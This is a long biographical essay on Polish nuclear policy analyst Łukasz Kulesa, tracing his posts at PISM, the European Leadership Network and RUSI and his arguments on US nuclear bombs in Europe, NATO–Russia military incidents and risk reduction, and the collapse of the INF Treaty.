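# Łukasz Kulesa: the career and work of a Polish nuclear policy analyst

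## Education, early work at PISM and government service, to 2014

Łukasz Kulesa is a Polish analyst of nuclear weapons policy, arms control and the military relationship between NATO and Russia. He is Deputy Head of Research at the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), a state-founded research institute in Warsaw, and Senior Associate Fellow at the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based think tank and network of past, present and future European leaders. Much of his writing is about what a country that borders Russia and has no nuclear weapons of its own should want its allies to do with theirs.

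Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response. Extended deterrence makes the same threat on behalf of allies. It has long been hard to make credible, because both the ally and the adversary have to believe that the United States would risk its own cities to protect another country's. NATO addresses this partly through nuclear sharing. The United States keeps B-61 gravity bombs in American custody at bases in Europe, and the host countries supply aircraft that could drop them in wartime. Analysts call these bombs tactical, non-strategic or sub-strategic (interchangeable terms here) to distinguish them from strategic weapons, the long-range forces that threaten an opponent's homeland.

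Arms control covers agreed limits on weapons or military activity, with ways to check that states keep to them. The broadest nuclear agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under its three pillars, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them (non-proliferation), the recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament, and all members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Members meet at periodic Review Conferences to assess progress, and slow disarmament makes it harder for them to agree on stricter rules against proliferation.

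### Training and posts

Kulesa studied law at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and took an MA in International Relations and European Studies at the Central European University in Budapest. According to a biographical note from ISODARCO, the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts, he joined PISM as an analyst in 2003, coordinated its International Security Project from 2005 to 2008 and became Acting Head of its Research Office in September 2008. The subjects of his early publications included reform of the UN Charter, Poland's part in stabilising Iraq, the Iranian nuclear crisis and NATO's operation in Afghanistan. He published *Missile Defence Dossier. The Polish Perspective* with a French foundation in 2007 and a book chapter on nuclear disarmament in 2008.

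By April 2010 he was Deputy Head of PISM's Research Office. Later that year he moved to the National Security Bureau, which supports Poland's president on security and defence, and was Deputy Director of its Strategic Analyses Department until 2012. A paper of November 2010 still gives his PISM title, so he probably moved at the very end of the year. The European Leadership Network's profile *Łukasz Kulesa* describes the Bureau's role as analytical support to the president's office. His published biographies do not connect him with any particular policy there, including President Bronisław Komorowski's public call in August 2012 for a Polish missile defence system, a subject Kulesa later wrote about.

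In 2012 he returned to PISM as head of its Non-proliferation and Arms Control Project. He held that position when he edited *The Future of NATO's Deterrence and Defence Posture* (2012), a collection of Central European views, and still held it in February 2014. PISM still listed him among its editors in August 2014, and he joined the ELN as Research Director that year.

### The 2009 proposal to withdraw American bombs

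PISM published Kulesa's *Reduce US Nukes in Europe to Zero, and Keep NATO Strong (and Nuclear)* on 26 March 2009, ten days before President Barack Obama, speaking in Prague, made a world without nuclear weapons an American goal. NATO was about to write a new Strategic Concept, the document that sets out its purposes, and Kulesa wanted the allies to decide what their nuclear weapons were for before debating where to keep them.

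Kulesa himself saw NATO's nuclear weapons as insurance. He argued that since the Cold War they had turned from a military tool into a political one, a "dormant deterrence" held against future dangers, and that they could not deter a Taliban fighter or a Somali pirate. A military planner might recommend a nuclear strike on a target such as a buried weapons store, but Kulesa doubted that NATO would ever lack another option, and he thought any nuclear use would have strategic effects whatever the type of weapon. The remaining danger was hostile states with nuclear arms, which he saw as an aggressive Russia, a nuclear Iran and perhaps later another nuclear-armed state in the Middle East. He wanted NATO to remain a nuclear alliance because of these states, and wrote that it might still need the element of terror to deal with them.

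If the bombs in Europe serve only as insurance, they are redundant, because the strategic arsenals of the United States and Britain already provide it. Kulesa proposed removing all of them and ending nuclear sharing. He cited an estimate by Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists that in 2008 the United States kept 150 to 240 of the bombs at six bases in Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and Turkey. The stock has since shrunk to about 100, still in five countries, according to an expert estimate given in *Still a useful myth* (Desmaele 2025).

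Kulesa argued that the credibility of the American promise to defend Europe rested on shared interests and on Washington's willingness to act, and that storing bombs on the continent added nothing to either. He called such bombs "hostages" that Europe no longer needed. He could hardly imagine Washington, London and Paris failing to respond to an attack on an ally, because that failure would destroy the West as a political unit. The argument is reasonable as long as the shared interests hold, but an ally that already doubts them will want something physical on the ground, and much of Central Europe had such doubts.

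Kulesa anticipated this. He wrote that the gravest danger for the region was an impression that NATO had gone "soft" on defending its members, so he proposed compensating measures. NATO would affirm the strategic forces as the supreme guarantee of its members' security. It would resume planning for attacks covered by Article 5, the treaty clause under which an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all, and hold more exercises on allied territory. He also wanted more alliance infrastructure in the newer member states and a missile defence covering every ally, and he expected some allies to ask for a larger American military presence near the eastern border.

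He saw three gains from withdrawing quickly. It would give NATO's members something to show at the 2010 NPT Review Conference, put them in a better position to press Russia about its own tactical weapons, and spare them a quarrel over replacing the ageing aircraft that carry the bombs.

The most contentious part of the plan was that NATO should decide alone. Kulesa was willing to invite Russia to follow with reductions, but he thought it a mistake to wait for them. In his view, an offer to negotiate would confirm Moscow's belief that NATO aimed the bombs at Russia. Moscow would then raise its other grievances, among them enlargement, Georgia, Ukraine and missile defence, and might use the talks to influence the alliance's internal decisions. He also doubted that Russia had much to offer, since a political pledge or the retirement of old weapons would be worth little to NATO.

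Kulesa argued that outsiders had misread Poland. Warsaw cared about its bond with the United States and NATO's ability to defend its territory, and he thought political cohesion and conventional forces mattered much more for both than nuclear weapons did. He took the quarrels over the Iraq war as evidence that nuclear sharing did not hold the alliance together in bad times. He also suggested that European money might do more for NATO's future if spent in Afghanistan rather than on new nuclear-capable aircraft. A post on the NATO Monitor blog, *Is Poland Ready to Agree the Removal of US Nuclear Weapons* (2010), called the paper unusual for a country with a reputation as a hardline supporter of the bombs and expressed hope that it reflected a real Polish debate.

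### What the region answered

Most of the regional objections were to unilateral withdrawal rather than to the paper itself, and Kulesa collected many of them. *Polish and Central European Priorities on NATO's Future Nuclear Policy* (2010) draws on his interviews with officials and experts in six Central European countries in August and September 2009. The interviewees feared that a unilateral withdrawal would weaken the link with America and the Article 5 guarantee, and that Russia would count it as a victory. A Hungarian official spoke of "opening Pandora's box". Kulesa suggested that the Baltic states might also have a more military reason to object, since the bombs gave NATO an escalation step between conventional forces and the strategic arsenal.

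The same interviews partly support the 2009 paper. Kulesa found that Central Europeans, with the possible exception of some Baltic analysts, did not value the bombs for their use in any future war. They wanted defence plans, exercises and NATO facilities, and he expected them to resist nuclear changes less as they obtained more of these. He also found no hard evidence for the German defence minister's claim that newer members would gladly host the weapons. NATO had declared in 1996 that it had no intention, no plan and no reason to station nuclear weapons on new members' territory, and Kulesa found it hard to imagine a change in these "three no's". He had therefore described the region's priorities well, but had underestimated how strongly it would react to NATO moving first.

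Participants at a meeting in Warsaw in July 2010 expressed the same mixture of views. ACA, BASIC, IFSH and PISM's *Credible Deterrence for NATO in the XXI Century* (2010), the organisers' report, records that Central and Eastern Europe's first and "natural" reaction to withdrawing the bombs had been opposition, because governments there tied them to the American presence in Europe. Several participants from the region nevertheless asked for nuclear reform alongside a package of Article 5 assurances, which is close to what Kulesa had proposed.

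The sharpest reply came from within his own institute, in Durkalec (2011). *Reductions of Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Europe* cited the 2009 paper as one view in the debate and argued that a withdrawal without Russian commitments was the outcome most favourable to Russia. By then Moscow was insisting that all American bombs be removed before talks began, and that the talks also cover missile defence, space weapons, conventional forces and other countries' nuclear arsenals. Kulesa had predicted much the same behaviour and saw it as a reason not to bargain, while Durkalec saw it as a reason not to withdraw the bombs without Russian commitments. Durkalec admitted that Russian reciprocity was highly improbable in the short term, so his approach, like Kulesa's, did not promise a reduction in Russian weapons.

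Polish diplomacy favoured negotiation. In early 2010 Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski joined first Sweden and then Norway in calling for step-by-step reductions that would include Russia. Somerville, Kearns and Chalmers met ministers and officials in Warsaw and concluded in *Poland, NATO and Non-Strategic Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (2012) that Poland wanted reciprocal steps and would not spend political capital on anything more radical. They added that it would probably not oppose even a unilateral withdrawal if the allies agreed on one and gave tangible assurances. The 2009 paper therefore differed from Polish policy more on the sequence of steps than on the final goal.

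Kulesa's own position had also changed. In *Roma Locuta, Causa Finita* (April 2010), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, he wrote that the question was now how to withdraw the weapons, not whether to. But he now expected NATO to make Russia an offer first and to keep American bombs in Europe until talks made real progress, while quietly letting any host country that wanted to stop hosting them do so. This was partly a forecast of what NATO's 28 governments could accept, so it may overstate how far he had changed his mind, though he did call it the only solution acceptable to all of them. In *Impact of U.S. Nuclear Reductions on European Security* (2013), he thought a new arms control treaty unlikely and looked instead to political understandings between Washington and Moscow.

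### Missile defence

On 17 September 2009 Obama cancelled the plan to base ten long-range interceptors at Redzikowo in northern Poland, which the US and Polish governments had agreed in August 2008. The decision set back one item in the 2009 compensation package within six months. Kulesa described these events in *Poland and Ballistic Missile Defense* (2014), a paper for Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations.

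Kulesa wrote that few people in Warsaw had worried much about Iranian missiles. Polish governments wanted American soldiers on Polish soil because they thought an attack on the soldiers' base would draw the United States into the fight, and they wanted the standing of a strategic partner. They asked for a security guarantee beyond Article 5 and for Patriot air defence systems, but got a promise of assistance "within the context" of the NATO treaty and a rotating Patriot battery whose first deployments came without missiles. Obama's replacement plan was to base a smaller type of interceptor at Redzikowo from 2018. In March 2013 Washington dropped the later phase that would have given the base a direct role in defending American territory. Kulesa saw this "rollercoaster ride" as part of the reason Poland decided to buy its own air and missile defences, including six medium-range batteries by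 2022.

The paper also bears on whether missile defence could replace the bombs as a deterrent. Interceptors deter by denial, making an attack less likely to succeed, whereas nuclear weapons deter by threat of punishment. Kulesa reported that Poland put punishment first and rejected the idea that missile defence could replace American bombs as the symbol of the transatlantic link. The system could cope with a limited attack, but it could not signal resolve to a country with an arsenal the size of Russia's. He was mostly describing Warsaw's position, but he raised little objection to it, and it made his earlier package look less substantial.

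### After Crimea

Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014 settled the matter for him, at least for the time being. On 24 March PISM published his Bulletin *Rażeni ukraińskim piorunem*, which European Sources Online lists under the English title *As if Struck by Lightning?*. A summit in The Hague on protecting nuclear material from terrorists prompted the Bulletin, but Kulesa spent much of it on whether the NPT would survive the crisis.

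Kulesa thought Ukraine would stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Three Ukrainian members of parliament had proposed leaving it, and many people regretted that Ukraine had given up the roughly 1,900 strategic and 3,000 tactical warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union. He answered that they forgot the circumstances of the 1990s: public feeling after the Chernobyl disaster, American pressure and the cost of an independent arsenal. Ukraine in 2014 had no plant for enriching uranium or recovering plutonium, and it would lose Western support if it tried to build a bomb.

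He expected security promises to lose value. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia had given Ukraine security assurances, but the text did not oblige anyone to act if one of them broke it. Kulesa reasoned that states such as North Korea and Iran would now demand firmer guarantees in return for nuclear concessions. Others that relied on American protection might hedge by developing the skills and delivery systems that would let them build weapons later. He named Saudi Arabia, Turkey and South Korea.

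He concluded that Poland and other NATO members bordering Russia needed guarantees backed by military capabilities, and should therefore continue to support keeping American bombs in Europe and modernising the B-61. If Russia openly brought nuclear weapons into the crisis, NATO could consider holding exercises with nuclear-capable aircraft or involving more allies in its nuclear strategy. Stationing bombs in additional countries would be a further escalation, which he considered the least likely step at that stage.

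That August he returned to the 2009 question in *Careful What You Wish For* (2014). Some American and European experts were now proposing to remove the bombs and spend the money saved, more than $10 billion over a decade, on conventional forces for the east. This closely resembled the package he had proposed in 2009, and he granted that it intuitively made "perfect sense", but he objected to its likely consequences. The eastern allies would accept withdrawal only in exchange for a substantial conventional build-up. Russia would probably respond to that build-up by relying more on its own tactical nuclear weapons and moving the missiles and aircraft that carry them closer to NATO, which could lead to calls to bring the American bombs back. In 2009 he had expected a withdrawal to embarrass Moscow, which would have to explain to its citizens why an "aggressive" alliance was giving up weapons.

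He also criticised the opposite proposal, to move bombs eastward or recruit new host countries. He argued that it would break the "three no's", divide the allies and give Russia a pretext for deployments of its own. The weapons would be no easier to use from a base further east, since a strike would still need allied consent and American authorisation. Kulesa advised NATO to leave its nuclear posture largely as it was and to strengthen its conventional presence on the eastern flank in measured steps.

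## Research Director at the European Leadership Network, 2014–2019

Kulesa's advice to NATO in August 2014 left open what would happen once Russian and Western forces operated close to each other every day with little contact between their commanders. Most of his writing at the ELN, where he was Research Director until 2019, is about that problem.

Shatabhisha Shetty and others set up the ELN in 2010. It is a non-profit organisation that tries to influence European security policy through research, private meetings and its network of leaders. Arms control is one of its main subjects. As research director, Kulesa wrote policy papers, usually with colleagues, and discussed the ideas with officials and foreign experts. In September 2016, for example, he and two others were rapporteurs at a two-day private workshop in Brussels (Kulesa, Raynova and Frear, 2016). Experts from eight countries, including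 Russia, took part, as did representatives of NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia and all NATO countries.

Russia's annexation of Crimea set the organisation's agenda. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Moscow in April 2014, and the NATO–Russia Council, the forum for regular talks between them, barely met for the rest of that year. Both sides also increased their military activity. NATO raised the number of fighters patrolling Baltic airspace from 4 to 16, and Russia held major exercises from the Black Sea to Kaliningrad, its exclave between Poland and Lithuania.

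The ELN's main answer was risk reduction, through measures such as hotlines, advance notice of exercises and agreed rules for ships and aircraft that make accidental or unintended war less likely. Governments give up less this way than under arms control because they can keep all their forces. They also do not have to trust each other, as long as both sides want to avoid a war by mistake. But a government that creates danger on purpose, to frighten its neighbours, has less reason to reduce it.

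### Close military encounters

The European Leadership Network (ELN) published its first study of the problem, *Dangerous Brinkmanship* (Frear, Kulesa and Kearns, 2014), on 10 November 2014. Kulesa wrote it with ELN researcher Thomas Frear and ELN director Ian Kearns. They used open sources, mostly press reports and official statements, to compile a list of almost 40 incidents from the previous eight months, which they sorted into three grades by risk of casualties and escalation.

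About 25 of the incidents were near-routine: they fitted an older pattern in which, for example, fighters shadowed the other side's reconnaissance flights. The paper graded 11 as serious because the behaviour was more aggressive or unusually provocative. In one, an armed Russian aircraft flew within 10 metres of a Swedish surveillance plane. The paper graded three as high-risk because they had a high probability of causing casualties or a direct military confrontation.

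One of the three high-risk cases involved a Scandinavian Airlines Boeing 737 that took off from Copenhagen for Rome on 3 March 2014 with 132 passengers. About 50 miles south-east of Malmö, it came close to a Russian reconnaissance aircraft that was not transmitting its position. Apparently only good visibility and the airline pilots' alertness prevented a collision. Frear and colleagues thought that a crash would have led to new sanctions and more NATO patrols, and that governments might then have started treating unidentified flights as threats to stop by force. In the other two cases, Russian agents abducted an Estonian security officer in Estonia, and Sweden searched for a suspected submarine near Stockholm.

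The evidence that such encounters really increased is fairly good. NATO officials counted more than 100 interceptions of Russian aircraft by late October, three times the figure for 2013, and Estonia recorded six violations of its airspace in 2014, compared with seven over the previous eight years. But NATO also had more fighters available for interceptions and had begun to tell the media more about them, so a count from open sources would probably have risen anyway. The paper notes that a series of violations over the Estonian island of Vaindloo may have an innocent explanation, since transport aircraft were responsible for most of them and St Petersburg handles air traffic control there.

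The grades depended on judgement. The Swedish military did not identify the vessel it had been looking for. *Russia – West Dangerous Brinkmanship Continues*, the European Leadership Network's 2015 update, added 27 incidents and classed another near-collision involving an SAS aircraft as serious rather than high-risk. Alexander Yermakov, an analyst at the Primakov Institute in Moscow, called the original brief "inherently biased". The brief does put most of the blame on Russia, but it also records that an American surveillance plane entered Swedish airspace without permission to get away from Russian fighters.

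Frear and colleagues believed that Russia's behaviour was probably deliberate. They suggested that Moscow wanted to test Western defences, shake its neighbours' confidence in NATO and warn Finland and Sweden against joining. Hotlines would not change such a policy, so they first recommended that Western diplomats persuade Russia's leaders to reconsider whether it was worthwhile and to behave as they had before March 2014. They also wanted civilian leaders on all sides to pass a message of restraint down the chain of command, and NATO to ensure that all its members interpreted its procedures for incidents in the same way.

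They also called for reliable channels the two sides could use immediately after a serious incident, and for more use of the Vienna Document, an OSCE agreement under which states exchange military information and notify one another of larger exercises. They suggested a separate arrangement for the Baltic Sea area, with extra inspections and consultations about unusual military activity. Kulesa returned to this idea in 2018.

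Two years later he, Frear and Denitsa Raynova reviewed the existing rules for such encounters in *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (European Leadership Network, 2016), which covers two kinds of bilateral agreement. Twelve NATO countries had an Incidents at Sea agreement with Russia, which applies to encounters on and over the high seas. Only four had an agreement on preventing dangerous military activities, which extends to land and territorial waters and binds all the armed forces. The allies most exposed to Russia, which were Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and the Baltic states, had neither. The agreements also did not deal properly with civilian traffic, which was the danger in the SAS case.

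The authors recommended updating these agreements and concluding new ones with the exposed countries. They thought a single NATO–Russia agreement would be difficult while relations remained tense, but wanted experts to start working on its terms. They had one encouraging precedent: in October 2015 the United States and Russia had quickly agreed on rules to keep their aircraft apart over Syria.

### The exercises report and NATO's reply

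Some close encounters happened because each side sent ships and aircraft to watch the other's exercises. The ELN brief *Preparing for the Worst* (August 2015), which European Sources Online credits to Kearns and Kulesa, compared two of these exercises.

The Russian one was a snap exercise, held without advance notice. It ran from 16 to 21 March 2015, beginning with the Northern Fleet in the Arctic and spreading across the country. The European Leadership Network counted 80,000 personnel, 65 warships, 15 submarines and 220 aircraft. Russian forces practised rapidly reinforcing outlying regions, including the Kola Peninsula, Kaliningrad, occupied Crimea and the Pacific island of Sakhalin.

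The European Leadership Network's *Anatomy of a NATO Exercise* (2015) describes the four exercises that made up NATO's Allied Shield, which ran from 5 to 28 June and involved 15,000 personnel from 19 allies and three partner countries. In one, ships and troops practised amphibious operations in Sweden and Poland. In another, airborne and armoured units fought an imaginary enemy state in Poland and the Baltic countries. In a third, NATO deployed its new rapid-reaction force for the first time, in a scenario in which enemy special forces and irregular fighters infiltrated allied territory. The fourth was a command exercise.

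Officials on both sides said that the opponents in the exercises were hypothetical, but Kearns and Kulesa concluded from the scale and nature of the exercises that each side was training "with the other side's capabilities and most likely war plans in mind". They added that neither leadership had decided on war and that war was not inevitable. Their inference about the opponent is convincing, since few other enemies would explain where and how the forces trained. It is weaker evidence of intentions, because an army that expects an attack also trains against its most likely attacker. *Russian snap exercises in the High North*, a study by NATO's own strategic communications centre (NATO StratCom COE), points out that the March exercise coincided with a large Norwegian exercise and an American one, and finds it reasonable to assume that Moscow intended a defensive response to what it perceived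 as provocation.

Kearns and Kulesa proposed that NATO and Russia tell each other more about their exercise schedules and make full use of the OSCE's existing measures. They suggested that politicians who wanted to reduce tensions could start by limiting the size or scenarios of exercises near the border. Their most ambitious proposal was to begin conceptual work on a treaty that would limit certain weapons in certain territories on both sides, with robust inspections.

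Dozens of newspapers and broadcasters covered the brief, and NATO objected on the day it appeared. According to DW's *NATO-Russia war games 'fuel tensions in Europe'*, NATO spokeswoman Carmen Romero denied that the alliance's exercises made war more likely and said NATO intended them to have "the opposite effect". NATO also complained that the brief misleadingly equated the two sides' exercises. VICE News reported that NATO had planned about 270 exercises for the year, while Russia had announced 4,000.

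The European Leadership Network replied the next day, in *Response to NATO Statement on ELN Report* (2015), that it had compared the exercises without equating them. Its brief had explained NATO's increase mostly as an effort to adapt and to reassure the allies closest to Russia, but described some Russian exercises as possible signals that Moscow was willing to coerce its neighbours. The ELN was right about its text, but it left NATO's other point largely unanswered. If exercises deter an attack, they may lower the risk of war even while raising tension, and comparing two exercises cannot show which effect is larger.

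Criticism also came from the other direction, with Dempsey (2015) arguing in *NATO Is Unprepared for Conflict With Russia* that the alliance was wholly unready for a competition with Moscow despite its exercises. However, NATO and the ELN proposed similar remedies. In November NATO (2015) called for inspections of snap exercises, lower thresholds for notifying exercises and common standards for handling incidents at sea and in the air.

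### Rules for a long confrontation

Kulesa prepared the next major brief himself, the European Leadership Network's *Towards a New Equilibrium* (February 2016), with some help from other specialists. He expected escalation to come from a cycle of action and reaction. Each new deployment or exercise would give the other side a reason for its own, and with more forces near the border, an incident between them would be more likely to escalate out of control.

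He proposed practical "rules of the game" under which both sides would make their exercises more predictable, discuss their military doctrines, limit the conventional forces they moved forward and avoid giving nuclear weapons a more central role. They would also agree on the order of these steps, taking into account the decisions due at NATO's Warsaw summit that July. In 2014 he and his co-authors had asked Russia to return to its earlier behaviour, but he was now looking for a way to live with the confrontation at lower cost and with less danger.

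Istomin (2016), a Russian scholar, offered the most thoughtful criticism in *The Air Is Getting Hotter*. He credited Kulesa with a more balanced view of Moscow than many of his European colleagues had. Kulesa had acknowledged deep Russian fears of Western military power and accepted that Russia might have a point about missile defence in Romania and Poland after the nuclear agreement with Iran. Istomin found the five proposals logical and useful but thought they missed the main cause of trouble. He argued that political changes, such as Finland and Sweden moving closer to NATO, would drive any new escalation, and that governments gave up contact between militaries first in a crisis.

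NATO's decision to suspend cooperation in 2014 supports Istomin on this last point. The Syrian arrangement supports Kulesa, because Washington and Moscow reached it while their relations were very bad. But it was a narrow agreement between two countries whose pilots were already flying in the same airspace. Restraint in deployments across eastern Europe would have required much more political will.

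The allies decided at Warsaw to send multinational battalions to Poland and the three Baltic states. In *NATO’s Evolving Modern Deterrence Posture*, Kulesa and Frear (2017) wrote that NATO was arguably succeeding every day in deterring an attack on its territory. But they asked whether its approach was sustainable and whether NATO and Russia had properly identified the risks in their own postures.

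### How a war might start

By the summer of 2017, ELN writers had begun to worry that neither allies nor adversaries could predict American policy under President Donald Trump. *Trump, Putin and the Growing Risk of Military Escalation* (Kulesa and Shetty, 2017) set out how a clash might begin.

An accident was the simplest case. A fighter might crash into a surveillance plane through pilot error or mechanical failure, and the side that lost people might retaliate. But Kulesa and Shetty thought an accident was unlikely to lead directly to war unless one side wanted a pretext. This was a change of emphasis from 2014, when the main theme had been the danger that a single incident could escalate.

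They were more concerned about inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately and the other misreads the action. If Russia raised the readiness of its long-range air defences in the Baltic area during a crisis, for example, NATO might take this for the first stage of an attack. Because Western analysts believed that Russian doctrine emphasised speed and surprise, NATO would be under pressure to decide quickly and to let commanders react on their own authority, leaving less time to discover the mistake.

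A deliberate attack was also possible. Russia might make one limited military move to break NATO's unity, then stop and leave the allies to accept the result or escalate. The paper considered this improbable because neither side could be confident of controlling what followed. It expressed more concern about mixed cases, in which nobody plans to use force at the outset but it comes to look like the only "logical" choice. A cyberattack might have effects the attackers had not foreseen, or outside powers might be drawn step by step into a local war, as was already happening in Syria.

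Their four recommendations follow from these scenarios, some more closely than others:

- The United States and Russia should keep their agreement on Syrian airspace and stay in regular contact there.
- Senior NATO and Russian officers should form a Military Crisis Management Group to discuss risks and explain their plans. It would sit outside the NATO–Russia Council so that it did not look like a return to business as usual.
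- Trump and Putin should repeat the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They could then discuss taking a significant number of strategic weapons off prompt-launch status, so that these could no longer fire at short notice.
- Both governments should try to save the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, and at a minimum extend New START, which limited their strategic arsenals.

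The crisis management group best addresses the danger of misreading. The treaties would help less during a crisis, but without them the two largest arsenals would have no legal limit for the first time in almost 50 years.

Kulesa and Shetty also suggested that war in Europe had become more likely than in the later decades of the Cold War. They gave no estimate for either period, and they rated several of their scenarios as unlikely. The claim is reasonable as a warning about poor communication and unpredictable leaders, but the brief does not show that it is true.

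### Arms control in the Baltic Sea area

In October 2018 the European Leadership Network published Kulesa's solo commentary on the prospects for deterrence and arms control in the region where most of the incidents in the 2014 brief had taken place. The commentary was a version of an article for the Latvian Institute of International Affairs.

The same cycle of action and reaction continued. Russia believed it was making up for the decline of its forces in the 1990s, while Western countries believed they were catching up with Russia's rearmament. Western governments feared that Moscow might exploit unrest or cyberattacks in a Baltic state, or make a quick, limited strike before NATO could bring in reinforcements. Russia's Zapad exercise of September 2017 had done little to ease these fears. Kulesa cited an estimate of about 45,000 troops, more than half of them outside the areas that Russia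 and Belarus had officially linked to the exercise.

He also found some reasons for reassurance. None of the region's military incidents since 2014 had caused casualties. NATO had kept to its "three no's" on nuclear weapons in the newer member states and had been careful not to break its 1997 pledge to Russia against permanently stationing substantial combat forces there. Russia had not announced a deployment of nuclear weapons to Kaliningrad.

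Even so, he called a regional arms control regime with limits on forces a "non-starter". Poland and the Baltic states wanted more weapons and allied troops, and would treat a Russian offer as an attempt to weaken NATO. Pressure from Germany, which was promoting conventional arms control, might make them more suspicious, since they already feared a bargain between Trump and Putin at their expense. Russia had also shown little interest. Even if the politics improved, a zone covering only the Baltic coast would miss long-range missiles and aircraft based elsewhere, as well as troops that could arrive quickly from outside.

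Kulesa suggested that an opportunity might come, "paradoxically", after both sides had completed their build-ups. Countries that felt able to stop a surprise attack might then accept limits, if only to save money. This is plausible for Poland and the Baltic states, which objected to limits because they felt exposed. But it does not fit easily with his account of the action-reaction cycle. If each side's improvements justify further improvements by the other, the two may never feel secure at the same time, and he did not explain what would break the cycle.

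For the interim he returned to risk reduction, suggesting that states could declare moratoria on some kinds of exercise, conclude additional confidence-building agreements under the Vienna Document and make more use of Incidents at Sea agreements. He also proposed a "Baltic security symposium" where former officials and military experts from ten countries, including Russia and Belarus, would work out specific proposals. He wanted Sweden, Finland or one of the smaller states, such as Latvia, Lithuania or Belarus, to lead it so that it would win the region's support.

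## Deputy Head of Research at PISM and director at RUSI, 2019–2025

Kulesa left the ELN in 2019 and returned to PISM as Deputy Head of Research. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and Shetty had asked Washington and Moscow to save in 2017, ended that August. In January 2020 he published a long paper on what the loss of the treaty meant for Europe and whether Europeans could do anything about it.

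### From Warsaw to London

At PISM he supervised research on international security, Russia, Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the European Union, according to a profile from the French think tank Institut Montaigne. He also edited his colleagues' work, and was one of three editors of Lorenz's April 2023 PISM policy paper, *Strengthening Deterrence a Priority for NATO at the Vilnius Summit*. Lorenz wanted NATO to reject outright the limits in its 1997 Founding Act with Russia. Five years earlier, Kulesa had counted NATO's care to stay within those limits as a reason for reassurance. Editors don't necessarily endorse the papers they edit, so this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

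He then became Director of Proliferation and Nuclear Policy at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. His biographies do not give a starting date, but he probably changed jobs between September 2023 and September 2024. PISM still listed him as an editor of its Bulletin on 26 September 2023, and the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, gave his RUSI title on a page it updated on 6 September 2024. He held the post until December 2025, according to his RUSI profile. The current director is Robert Jordan.

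Kulesa directed RUSI's Proliferation and Nuclear Policy group, which lists five programmes: deterrence and nuclear risk, the spread of nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them, the security side of civil nuclear power, chemical and biological threats, and building expert networks. Its staff brief officials and members of parliament and write some of their analysis for private readers only. They also run the UK Project on Nuclear Issues, which brings young scholars and professionals together with established experts. Malcolm Chalmers, who co-wrote the 2012 study of Polish views on the American bombs, was one of Kulesa's colleagues at RUSI.

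### The end of the INF Treaty

Kulesa wrote *The Crisis of Nuclear Arms Control and Its Impact on European Security* (2020) for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a group of six research institutes that the EU helps to fund. He used "arms control" broadly, as the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin did, to mean any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for.

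Cold War negotiators wanted arms control to provide two kinds of stability. Arms race stability means that neither side fears having to match a breakthrough by the other. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first or by escalating to nuclear weapons in a confrontation. Kulesa suspected that people overrate the treaties' part in ending the Cold War, since they mostly adjusted the two arsenals to suit their missions rather than cutting them. But he called their contribution to preventing nuclear war "incontestable", which is too strong because no one can prove why a war did not happen.

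The INF Treaty of 1987 had eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of breaking it with a cruise missile, the 9M729, and Kulesa judged that Russia never answered the charge adequately. In February 2019 the United States suspended its compliance and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia then suspended its compliance too. By the end of the year the United States had tested two missiles of the kind the treaty had banned.

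Neither side rushed to deploy. The United States said it had no plans for a nuclear-armed version, and NATO's Secretary General said there were no plans to station such weapons in Europe. President Vladimir Putin promised that Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did, but he excluded the 9M729, the missile at the center of the dispute.

New START was the only treaty left limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and provided for on-site inspections. It would lapse in February 2021 unless both presidents agreed to extend it. Putin offered to extend it immediately and without conditions. The Trump administration was still reviewing whether to extend it and hoped for a treaty that included China, which had already refused.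 American critics also complained that New START did not limit Russia's large stock of tactical weapons.

Everything else that mattered to Europe rested on political promises. Under the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992, American, Soviet and then Russian leaders had withdrawn large numbers of tactical weapons without a treaty or any way to verify the withdrawals. NATO's "three no's" on deploying nuclear weapons in its newer member states were also political promises.

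Kulesa thought the crisis had causes beyond Russian cheating and American impatience. In his view, governments had been losing interest in arms control since the mid-1990s and, as their disputes multiplied, had chosen to strengthen deterrence instead. Washington and Moscow were also attached to a two-sided model from the 1960s and 1970s that could not easily include China or other kinds of weapon. He considered technology perhaps the most important cause. Earlier negotiators had adapted when missiles began to carry several warheads each, but nobody had done the same for long-range conventional precision weapons, missile defence or cyberattacks. He was particularly concerned that where conventional and nuclear systems are mixed, a country under conventional or cyber attack might conclude that its nuclear forces were the target.

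On this account, the crisis was harder to fix than the 2019 headlines suggested. If the model was out of date, Russia would have saved the treaty by returning to compliance, but the larger problem would have remained.

### What Europe stood to lose

European governments had never taken part in these talks, but Kulesa listed several consequences for them. The most direct was military. New Russian missiles would mainly increase the threat to NATO members further from the Russian border, because Poland and the Baltic states were already within reach of shorter-range missiles that the treaty had allowed. Countries such as Ukraine might also build conventional intermediate-range missiles, which he expected to add to the danger.

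As long as treaties kept Russia's arsenal predictable, France and Britain could plan their much smaller forces with some confidence that they would be large enough to deter. American-Russian talks also spared them pressure to join and cut their own arsenals. Kulesa expected both countries to rethink their approach to deterrence as well as arms control.

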